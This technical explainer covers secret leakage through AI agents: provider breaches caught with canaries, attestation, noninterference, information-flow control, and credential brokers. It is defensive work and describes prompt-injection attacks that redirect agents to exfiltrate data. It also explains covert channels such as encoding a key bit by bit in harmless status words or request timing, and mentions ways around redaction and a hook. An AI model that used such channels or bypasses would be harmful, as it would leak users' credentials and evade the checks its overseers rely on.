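The usual solution to scattered output paths is to centralize them. A company can require all its agents to send model requests through one gateway, traces through one collector and messages to other agents through one checkpoint. This leaves far fewer redactors to maintain, and they also cover agents that the company's developers didn't write.

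El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a checkpoint for internal paths on 120 scenarios. It masked private facts in messages and memory unless the receiving agent was allowed to have them. Leaks on those paths fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data that the checkpoint had masked. Leaks in the final reply, which the checkpoint didn't cover, hardly changed, going from 8.2% to 8.1%.

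Gateways can redact secrets in the traffic that reaches them. A model gateway would see the commands that Claude Code saves in its settings file, because the model writes them. But if the gateway masked a password in one of these commands before it reached the harness, the command would fail, and if the gateway waited until the next request, the settings file would already contain the password. The gateway does not see what a tool sends over its own connection.

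A company can route all network traffic through a proxy. Most of that traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it. This requires installing the company's own certificate on every machine, and some programs will not connect through such a proxy. Restricting where agents may connect helps against unknown servers but less against GitHub, which developers need for daily work. The screenshots that Glow found went to GitHub. According to Heaton, 93% of the cases were under employees' personal usernames, so a scanner that checks only the company's account would miss them.

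Companies can find some of these gaps the way the Grok Build researcher did, by giving an agent a canary, letting it work, and then searching the disk, the trace store and the decrypted network traffic for the canary. The test should include a command that fails, a run killed halfway, and a click on "don't ask again".

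## What remote services do with a secret they receive

A company can search its own disks and network traffic for a canary, but not a model provider's servers. Once a secret reaches another company, its safety depends on logs, employees, suppliers and defences that the customer can't inspect.

Some services have to receive a secret. In the deployment example, the hosting service checks the API key before it lets the deployment command continue. It issued the key, so receiving it reveals nothing new. The model provider doesn't need the key and receives it only because the error message contained it. The same is true of a trace store and of a router, a service that forwards model requests to other companies. Masking the key in the model's reply doesn't affect the copies these services have already received.

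Agents make this exposure worse because they resend the key with every later request, so an attacker who copies one provider's traffic for only a few minutes has many chances to catch it. A router may also send those requests to different companies, so several providers can receive the same key during a long task.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The best evidence on what happens to such secrets comes from a team led by HD Moore at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. From July to November 2026, the team put canaries in nearly two million prompts, sent the prompts to widely used AI services and waited for somebody to use the canaries. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored requests for zero data retention, which is a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after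 processing them.

According to Cornelißen's *Dragos* (2026), the canaries were AWS keys, hostnames, web links and passwords. Constantin explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) that the AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. A thief could therefore log in but would find nothing to steal.

Dragos found that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for customers. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest case. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests before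 any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived.

Whoever stole the keys tested some within hours, then listed stored files, searched for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. The keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, since one rented server used secrets from both. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

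Other secrets leaked without a break-in. One marketplace for AI models sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers undercut the others, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand, then tested several of the AWS keys from the same machine. One of those keys had passed through a router that forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

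Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so asking for privacy apparently made no difference.

### How a canary identifies the leak

Each canary key appeared in exactly one request, so the researchers can record when they sent it, to which service, for which model and with which privacy settings. When somebody tries to use a key, the AWS account logs the attempt, and the researchers look up the key in their records. If they had put the same key in a thousand requests, its use would prove only that at least one of them had leaked.

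However, a canary identifies only the route through which a key leaked, not the company that leaked it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that a request can pass through several routers and a marketplace seller before it reaches the company that runs the model, and each of them can read the whole prompt.

Comparing routes can narrow this down. Suppose routers A and B both forward requests to hosts X and Y:

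| Route | Does anyone use the canaries? |
|---|---|
| A, then X | Yes |
| B, then X | Yes |
| A, then Y | No |
| B, then Y | No |

The leak is probably at host X, because it happens with either router but only with that host. Nobody could tell from the first route's results alone whether router A or host X was responsible.

The Chinese lab's case is similar. McDaniel reports that the lab's link-opening program returned two or three days after a request, whichever router had carried it. The program also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts of the lab's models. The routers and hosts varied, but the lab's models were always involved, so Dragos concluded that those prompts were reaching the lab.

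Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. It also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of canary. A login with a planted AWS key is strong evidence that somebody extracted the key and wanted to use it. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because a security scanner may open links automatically without anyone reading the prompt. One large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Opening links is part of a search service's function, but that hardly explains visits two months later.

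The method misses anyone who reads a prompt without using the keys in it. A provider could store prompts for years, train a model on them or let employees browse them, and the AWS accounts would record nothing. A careful thief could also recognise the keys as bait, or wait to use them until the researchers have stopped watching. The number of leaks that Dragos found is therefore a minimum for the routes it tested.

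Those routes included routers, a reseller marketplace, companies that host other developers' models, and some large providers. The results can't be used to estimate a leak rate for AI services in general, and they don't show that connecting directly to Anthropic or OpenAI is as risky as using the cheapest seller on a marketplace. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that Dragos considers connecting directly to the company that provides the service to be the option with the least exposure. A breach there or a data-sharing agreement could still expose a prompt.

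### What OpenRouter and the providers did

OpenRouter, a widely used router, responded on 22 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) from its zero-data-retention option. Some of the 125 belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew others as a precaution, so the number isn't a count of proven leaks. The findings didn't show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

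OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. It requires assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

It didn't name the three providers. Based on a social media post, Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

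Dragos's report did not name the Chinese lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed users' data even when they had opted out of storage. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter had also emailed its users about MiniMax, warning that third parties might have read prompts and outputs and advising users to replace their keys. Someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

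According to the anoni.net summary, MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked zero data retention. MiniMax has switched this off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It found no sign in the requests it checked that anything else had reached third parties.

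Automatic visits would explain many of the opened links, but they don't easily explain one incident. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The full link could also have come from a log of web addresses. Even so, if the prompt was one of those sent to MiniMax, people were reading material that the customer expected nobody to keep.

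Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

Together AI, which hosts models from several developers, had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mainly from four days in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's coding agents then published a credential on GitHub that opened the private store holding these samples. An outsider downloaded them, including five planted credentials. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider also tested secrets found in the samples. A customer's redactor could have kept a key out of the samples only by masking it before sending the request. Phala and another host, Novita, have also published notices.

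### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention would have helped at Together AI if it had prevented the company from saving the samples, because a prompt that no one stores can't leak from storage months later. But a provider has to hold the readable prompt in memory while the model processes it, and an attacker who controls the server can copy it then. In at least two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked zero data retention.

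The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A customer who has a zero data retention agreement with a router has no agreement with a marketplace seller that secretly receives the request from the router. OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaims responsibility for how model providers handle the text it sends them, according to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for Third-Party AI Provider Data Handling*. OpenRouter can remove a provider that breaks its rules, as it did in November, but by then the provider already has the prompts.

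A customer can also believe that the setting is on when it isn't. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that merely store them. To exclude those too, a developer must change `provider.data_collection` from "allow", the default, to "deny", or set `provider.zdr` to true. According to OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026), the company added separate switches for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and all smaller providers in May. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers behind a router themselves and to check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

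### What each kind of assurance establishes

A customer who can't inspect a provider has to rely on indirect evidence:

| Assurance | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the provider owes the customer | Whether the provider complies, and what companies further along the route do |
| Audit report | That an auditor found certain controls in place during a past period | Systems outside the audit, and anything that has changed since |
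| Deletion notice | That the provider claims to have deleted particular records | Backups, and copies that somebody else made earlier |
| Silent canary | That nobody has visibly used this bait so far | Whether anyone has read or stored it |
| Remote attestation | Which code was running on a particular machine | Whether that code sends data elsewhere |

A contract is useful mainly after a leak, because it lets the customer demand compensation. But the customer first has to learn of it, and even the three breached providers hadn't noticed their own leaks.

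For the same reason, an audit might not have found those breaches. An auditor usually examines a sample of a company's records and procedures, and that sample may show no trace of an attacker the company hasn't noticed. An audit is better at finding that a safeguard is missing, for example that every employee can open a log.

Deleting the stored addresses limits future leaks from MiniMax's log, but it doesn't undo the posting of the link on Feishu. Unless MiniMax kept a copy for investigators, the deletion also removed evidence that could have shown what the system had collected. Together AI could delete its samples too, but not the copies the outsider had downloaded.

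Canaries are the only item in the table that a customer can use without the provider's cooperation, but they need time. A test that ended after one day would have missed the visits to MiniMax links 40 hours or more after the request, and one that ended after three weeks would have missed the link on Feishu.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a customer check which program will read a prompt before sending it. The program runs in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips with this feature. Miller describes how providers use it for what they call private inference, and the process usually goes as follows:

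1. The provider publishes the program's source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a hash, so any change to the program produces a different one.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware calculates the fingerprint of the program it has actually loaded.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected machine.
4. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
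5. The customer's software checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches the published one.
6. If both checks succeed, the software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the program inside the protected machine can decrypt it.

A router or reseller between the customer and the machine then handles only encrypted text. In the table of routes above, A and B could no longer read the prompt, which would leave X as the only suspect. Public logs can also store the certificates, so auditors can later check which program was running on a given day.

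This is much stronger evidence than a promise, because a provider can't swap in a program that records prompts without changing the fingerprint. The customer still has to trust the chip maker and the hardware's resistance to tampering. The customer's software must also perform the check in step 5. If it accepts any certificate, or lets a router do the check, the customer is again relying on a promise.

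### Why attested code can still pass data on

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't limit what the program does. Suppose the program in the protected machine accepts requests for twenty models but runs only fifteen. For the other five, it decrypts the prompt and forwards it to another company. The certificate is still valid, because the hardware is genuine and the program is the published one, but the other company can read any API key in the prompt.

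Error reporting can cause the same problem. If the program sends a failed request to an outside monitoring service, the attestation covers the code that sends it but not the service that receives it. Somebody has to read the source code and trace every connection out of the protected machine to find such a path, and repeat this for each new version the provider publishes. A safer design blocks all outgoing connections except the encrypted reply to the customer and makes that restriction part of the attested code.

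Phala runs only protected hardware of this kind, and it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller notes that providers using such hardware are overrepresented in this small sample, since together they handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes a day. OpenRouter hasn't explained each removal, so Phala's apparent removal doesn't prove that the hardware failed or that the code forwarded prompts.

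According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published papers on the idea. Private inference would protect a key from the provider's employees and from many attackers on its network. But the model would still receive the key and could repeat it in a tool call that the agent's harness sends to a different service.

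## Why clean output does not prove correct handling

When a redactor searches an agent's reply and finds nothing, people may take that to mean any of three things:

- The text contains none of the strings or patterns on the redactor's list.
- The text reveals nothing about the secret.
- The secret will never get out by any path.

A working redactor shows only that the text contains nothing on its list. It can miss a key that is present but encoded in Base64 or split in two. Text can also reveal a secret without containing it, even in disguised form.

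### Leaking a key with two harmless words

Suppose a deployment script reads the hosting key and prints "ok" if its first bit is 1 and "done" if it is 0. A filter would have nothing to mask in either word, but anyone who sees the output and knows how the script works learns the bit, which rules out half of all possible keys.

The script can then do the same with the next bit. Six bits can identify any one of 62 letters and digits, so 240 status messages reveal a 40-character key. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could print that many in one task. Sim mentions a cruder version, in which code prints a key one character at a time, so no single output matches the key.

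Small leaks of this kind also happen by accident. A script might print "old key format, using legacy login" only when the key has a certain prefix. That reveals the type of key, which is usually harmless, but the message still depends on the secret.

### What "reveals nothing" means

The exact form of this claim is noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for systems whose users have different clearances. As Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009), removing every command issued by users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance see.

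For a single program, lecture slides by Chong give a definition that compares two runs. In slightly simpler notation, a program P is noninterfering if, for all starting states s₁ and s₂:

s₁ =L s₂ implies P(s₁) =L P(s₂)

P(s) is the state in which the program finishes after starting from s, and =L means that two states agree on everything public. To test the deployment script, let s₁ and s₂ differ only in the first bit of the key:

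| Program | Output if the bit is 0 | Output if the bit is 1 | Noninterfering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "ok" | "ok" | "ok" | Yes |
| Chooses the word by the bit | "done" | "ok" | No |

A redactor can itself break noninterference, because a gap in the text can reveal a secret, as with the masked word "fortran". A program that prints every number from 0000 to 9999 without reading the user's PIN produces the same output for every PIN. If a redactor then masks the number that matches the PIN, the gap reveals it. A long random key is safe from this, because no program could print every possible value.

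### Why one run is not enough

If the first bit of the key is 1, both programs in the table print "ok", so searching that output can't reveal which program ran. The difference appears only in a second run with a key whose first bit is 0.

Volpano (1999) made this distinction in *Safety versus Secrecy*. Whether a run satisfies a safety property depends on that run alone. Clarkson and Schneider give the example that a system must never write to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this by stopping the forbidden write. "This string never appears in the output" is also a safety property, so a redactor can enforce it. Secrecy is a relation between runs, and Volpano showed that it has no sound and complete monitor, meaning one that stops every violation and nothing else. A monitor can still prevent leaks by stopping too much, for example by blocking all output once a program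 has read the key.

Clarkson and Schneider call properties of whole sets of runs hyperproperties. They describe a system that unpredictably prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so it can print either number whatever the secret is. A second system always prints the secret bit. Each of its runs could also have come from the first system, so no single run looks wrong, but the second system reveals the bit every time.

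If the unpredictable system picks each option equally often, it still leaks the secret bit, but more slowly. When the bit is 1, the system prints 1 two thirds of the time, so an observer who sees enough runs can work out the bit. Language models have the same problem because their output usually involves chance. *GIF* (2026), a paper on measuring information flow through these models, describes noninterference as too strong a target for agents, because any token may weakly affect every later one.

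Comparing runs is another useful test. Self-composition runs two copies of a program with different secrets and the same public data, then checks that the public results match. A team could similarly run an agent twice, with a different canary each time, and compare its replies, files and network requests. The team would have to switch off the model's randomness or repeat each run many times, because otherwise the results would differ even if the canary had no effect.

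Two random keys have different first bits half the time, so a test of ten random pairs would miss the "ok" and "done" leak only about once in 1,000 tries. But a program that behaves differently for one particular key would pass with almost any number of random pairs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys more systematic ways to check such properties.

### Signals outside the output

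A program can also leak a secret without printing anything. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to its owner. Besides files and messages, Lampson listed several less obvious routes:

- The program can encode data in the bill for its services.
- It can open and close a file while another program keeps testing whether the file is in use. Each test passes on one bit.
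- It can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can measure the slowdown. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable.

An agent can also leak a secret through the number of tokens on a bill, its choice between two public web pages, or the time between requests. For example, an agent's script could wait one second before a request to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. It could send 240 bits in about six minutes, even if every request contained the same harmless text.

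Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity, but thought that designers could block the ones they knew about. For example, a proxy could release all requests on a fixed schedule, which hides the script's timing but slows everything down. Limiting how much a channel can carry causes less slowdown. At one bit a day, a random 40-character key with 238 bits would take about eight months to leak. If the company replaces the key every month, an attacker gets at most 31 bits of each key, leaving 207, far too many to guess.

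### Why no program can check every other program

Instead of watching the output, a company might want to check code before an agent runs it. Suppose it had a checker that could read any program and always say correctly whether that program would ever print the secret. Take any program P that has no access to the secret, and build a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run P and throw away its output.
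2. When P finishes, print the secret.

Q prints the secret if and only if P halts, so the perfect checker could determine whether P halts by checking Q. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

A time limit removes this obstacle in principle, because someone could run the program up to the limit with every possible key. But there are more than 10⁷¹ possible 40-character keys, too many to test in practice.

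The argument rules out only a perfect advance test for arbitrary code. A checker can still be reliable if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. Volpano, Smith and Irvine designed typing rules and proved that every program that follows them is noninterfering. Under these rules, each variable is either secret or public. The first rule forbids copying a secret value into a public variable, and the second forbids changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The deployment script breaks the second rule. A script that printed "ok" in both branches would also break it, although it would leak nothing.

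A company can write its own harness under such restrictions, but it can't easily impose them on an agent with a terminal, because the agent may write and run almost any program.

### Labels instead of patterns

Information-flow control applies the same idea while an agent is running. It records where data came from, so it doesn't need to recognise a secret by its appearance. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

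1. Label all data that the agent reads, for instance with the people allowed to see it.
2. Give anything derived from that data the strictest combination of the labels.
3. Check the labels before each tool call, and allow it, block it or ask a person.

Suppose an agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on both emails without approval.

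If the agent has read the hosting key, its next message gets the key's label regardless of its content. A policy can then block "ok" as it would block the key itself, but it would also block an "ok" that had nothing to do with the key.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that limits this overblocking by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model without tools answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries only one bit. For a secret, someone would also have to limit the number of questions, since 240 yes-or-no questions could extract the key.

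FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It restricts the direct copying of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data. Its model also excludes timing and network packet size. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect ban every tool call that might write something public once an earlier call might have read confidential data.

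FIDES makes two assumptions that matter especially for passwords and keys. It labels users' messages as public by default, so a key they paste into the chat gets the wrong label unless a developer changes the setting. It also assumes that no attacker can see requests sent to the model, so it doesn't treat sending a key to the model provider as a leak. Dragos's evidence of stolen prompts makes that assumption risky with some providers.

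### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks. Its attacks use prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, none did. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers found on inspection that they weren't real breaches.) The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking:

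| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies, without variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, without tools, reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks policies before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can't add steps to the program, though it can still determine which planned branch runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that the protection also depends on someone writing a correct policy for each tool.

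The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no tool policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which trusted all of the text and also sent the email. In a larger benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and data separately, the rate fell to 0.0%.

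Estimates of CaMeL's cost vary widely, and most come from researchers who propose a rival system:

- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task.
- *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, against 6.3 without protection.
- *AgentSys* (2026) found that no attack succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 30% of tasks when there was no attack.
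- Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed without attacks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. Many of the programs that the models wrote didn't run.

FIDES can cost more than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports costs of $76.07 for FIDES and $5.40 for CaMeL on 17 computer-use tasks.

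Stronger models should reduce some of these losses. FIDES completed more tasks with OpenAI's o1 than with GPT-4o, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their design reduced performance less as models improved. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. When Girrens and Wang turned on information-flow control in their system SPA, its task completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside data.

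These experiments measured whether attackers could hijack an agent, not how often passwords leaked. The FIDES tests hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. FIDES is also still an experimental feature in Microsoft's Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026), and the version in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent doesn't yet cover every tool.

### Never receiving the secret

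A component that never receives the secret, directly or through other data, offers a much simpler guarantee. Its output doesn't depend on the secret, so it is noninterfering, and nobody has to inspect its code or output. This holds even for an agent that writes arbitrary programs, because those programs have no secret to print. A credential broker relies on this when it adds the key, outside the agent, to approved requests.

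The agent may still learn from the replies it gets. If a request succeeds, the agent knows the key is valid. It could also try to make the broker send the key to the wrong server. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such system by sending requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the key.

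No login system can satisfy noninterference exactly, because its answer has to depend on the password. But the answer can reveal very little. A wrong guess at a six-digit code rules out one of a million possibilities, which reveals about 0.0000014 bits, while a correct guess reveals the whole code, or about 20 bits.

Practical systems therefore define permitted exceptions, such as "the hosting key may go to the hosting service". An attacker may try to trigger an exception, for example with a web page that contains a hidden request to send the key. Microsoft's policies guard against this with a rule called robust declassification, which lets an agent release restricted data on its own only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. The rule doesn't help if a person writes the exception too broadly.

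### How much a clean test shows

Without a proof, a company can run the agent many times and count leaks. If each run leaks with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the leak rate were 1% or higher, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. In statistical terms, 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation for larger tests is 3/n:

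| Clean runs | Upper limit on the leak rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% still allows ten leaks a day from an agent that runs 1,000 tasks daily.

Small tests provide very little evidence of correct handling. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a 0% success rate for one attack after five trials, which is compatible with a true rate of 45%. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks, all with the expected result, but they chose the checks deliberately and state that such a sample can't support an estimate of how common leaks are, so even the 17% in the table would be unjustified. Kenney and colleagues also note that a timeout in two of their checks shows only that a server was unreachable during that run.

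The calculation requires independent runs that resemble real use. Repeating one task 300 times with the model's randomness switched off is closer to a single test than to 300. If no run crashes, the runs don't show whether error reports leak secrets. The calculation also assumes that researchers detect every leak. If their detector finds only 60% of leaks, 300 clean runs put the true rate below about 1.7%, not 1%.

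The calculation doesn't hold against attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. A malicious tool might leak the key only after it receives a particular 20-character phrase. Random tests would almost certainly never include the phrase, but the attacker can use it every time. Attackers can also keep trying, and if each attempt works 0.5% of the time, 1,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

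Testing a defense against only a standard attack can make it look far more effective than it is. Xu and colleagues also tested IPIGuard, which plans an agent's tool calls before reading any results. IPIGuard reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 16.9% to 4.7%. But when the attacker planted a record that matched the user's own description of an item, the success rate fell only from 47% to 41%.

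### When the logs show nothing

After a suspected leak, people usually search the logs. The value of an empty result depends on how complete the logs are. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a run leaked a key, and its logs would record one in five such leaks. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.2%. If the logs don't cover the path a leak would have used, the chance stays at 10%.

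Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly produces wrong results that reveal the fault, while a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign of the leak. Redacted logs make this worse, because a log has no redaction markers whether the run leaked nothing or the redactor missed the leak.

Ordinary logs may not show which keys to replace. Sim keeps a separate record of the secrets each run fetched, but its execution logs list every secret the run could have read, and they expire after a set period. An investigator who has only such logs should assume the run used every secret it could read.

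## When redaction is useful as a second layer

The first layer of protection should keep secrets away from the agent, which leaves redaction to catch the ones that reach it anyway.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker adds the secret to approved requests so that the agent never holds it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents that run in a sandbox on the developer's machine. In the deployment example, it would work like this:

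1. The developer stores the hosting key outside the sandbox, usually in the operating system's keychain, and names the hosting service as the only place it may go.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally hold the key holds a placeholder.
3. The agent runs the deployment command, which sends a request containing the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

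If the command then fails and prints its key, the error message contains only the placeholder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes the same arrangement for agents that Anthropic hosts.

Docker's proxy replaces the placeholder only in chosen request headers. If it also replaced it in request bodies, an agent could post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would publish the real key.

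*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares three kinds of broker. It is an individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards and has not been adopted as a standard.

| Design | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy adds the key | Nothing usable elsewhere | Every request depends on the proxy, which also slows it down |
| Broker issues a short-lived token | A temporary credential with narrow permissions | A thief can use the token until it expires |
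| Broker lends the real key, then revokes it | The real key | If revocation fails, the key stays valid |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens where a service supports them, because the agent can then call the service directly. agentgateway (2026), which develops a proxy, objects that "Shrinking the window isn't the same as closing it". The proxy is better for keeping secrets out of output, because a temporary token can still end up in a log.

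A broker also gathers many keys in one place. Hartman describes an attack in March 2026 that put credential-stealing code into published versions of LiteLLM, which holds keys for many AI providers. Permit's *Security* page warns that its broker stores keys unencrypted unless the operator switches on a separate vault.

The agent must also not be able to bypass the broker. fnox's *Credential proxy* notes that without a sandbox, an agent running as the same user can ask fnox for the real value. With fnox's sandbox on, the proxy is the agent's only connection to the network.

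### AWS's references and wrapper

Many brokers handle only web requests, but the database password in the example travels over the database's own protocol. AWS's reference-and-wrapper design covers such cases. In place of the password, the agent writes a reference:

`{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db-creds:SecretString:password}}`

The agent runs the database command through a wrapper called `asm-exec`. The wrapper fetches the password from AWS's secret store, puts it into the command's arguments and starts the command as a separate process. The model has the password's name but not its value.

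The agent has written instructions to use these references. A hook also blocks tool calls that would fetch the value directly, and its refusal message includes a reminder to use a reference.

AWS warns that this is "not a security boundary", and the design has several gaps:

- The wrapper needs AWS credentials or a local service that can fetch the secret. If the agent can reach either, it could write a script that makes the same request in a form the hook doesn't recognise.
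- The real password appears in the command's arguments. A list of running processes could expose it, which is how the Azure key leaked in Xia and Park's example.
- The agent still receives the command's output, and AWS describes no filter on it. A command that prints its arguments would apparently show the password to the model.
- The hook loads when a session starts, so a developer who installs it halfway through has no protection until the next session.

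AWS therefore recommends limiting which secrets the agent's account can fetch, and monitoring access to them.

Redaction would fit well here because the wrapper holds the exact password while the command runs, so it could mask that value in the output. This would hide the password if a command printed it by accident, but an agent that wanted to see it could get around the redaction by encoding the password first.

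### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's product, Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. An agent's code receives the names of connectors, each of which stands for one outside service. The vault adds the credential to requests to that service's configured address.

The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and one with a connector for GitHub. They fixed the expected result of each of the 16 checks in advance. The checks looked for credentials in environment variables and 12 common file locations, among other places, and found none. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code had supplied no credential. Without that success, finding no credentials might have meant only that the sandbox had no network access. OpenAI's service rejected requests for lack of a key while the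 GitHub connector was attached, so the vault wasn't adding GitHub's key to every request.

All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately because the key stayed secret. The failure could still lead to a leak, since a developer in a hurry might respond by pasting the key into the chat.

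The test didn't cover redirects, browser tools, login token renewal or approved services that become malicious. It also didn't verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates customers. The three services that repeat whatever they receive were not approved destinations, so the absence of the key from their replies doesn't show what happens when an approved service sends the key back.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. These are expert judgements rather than measurements:

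| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
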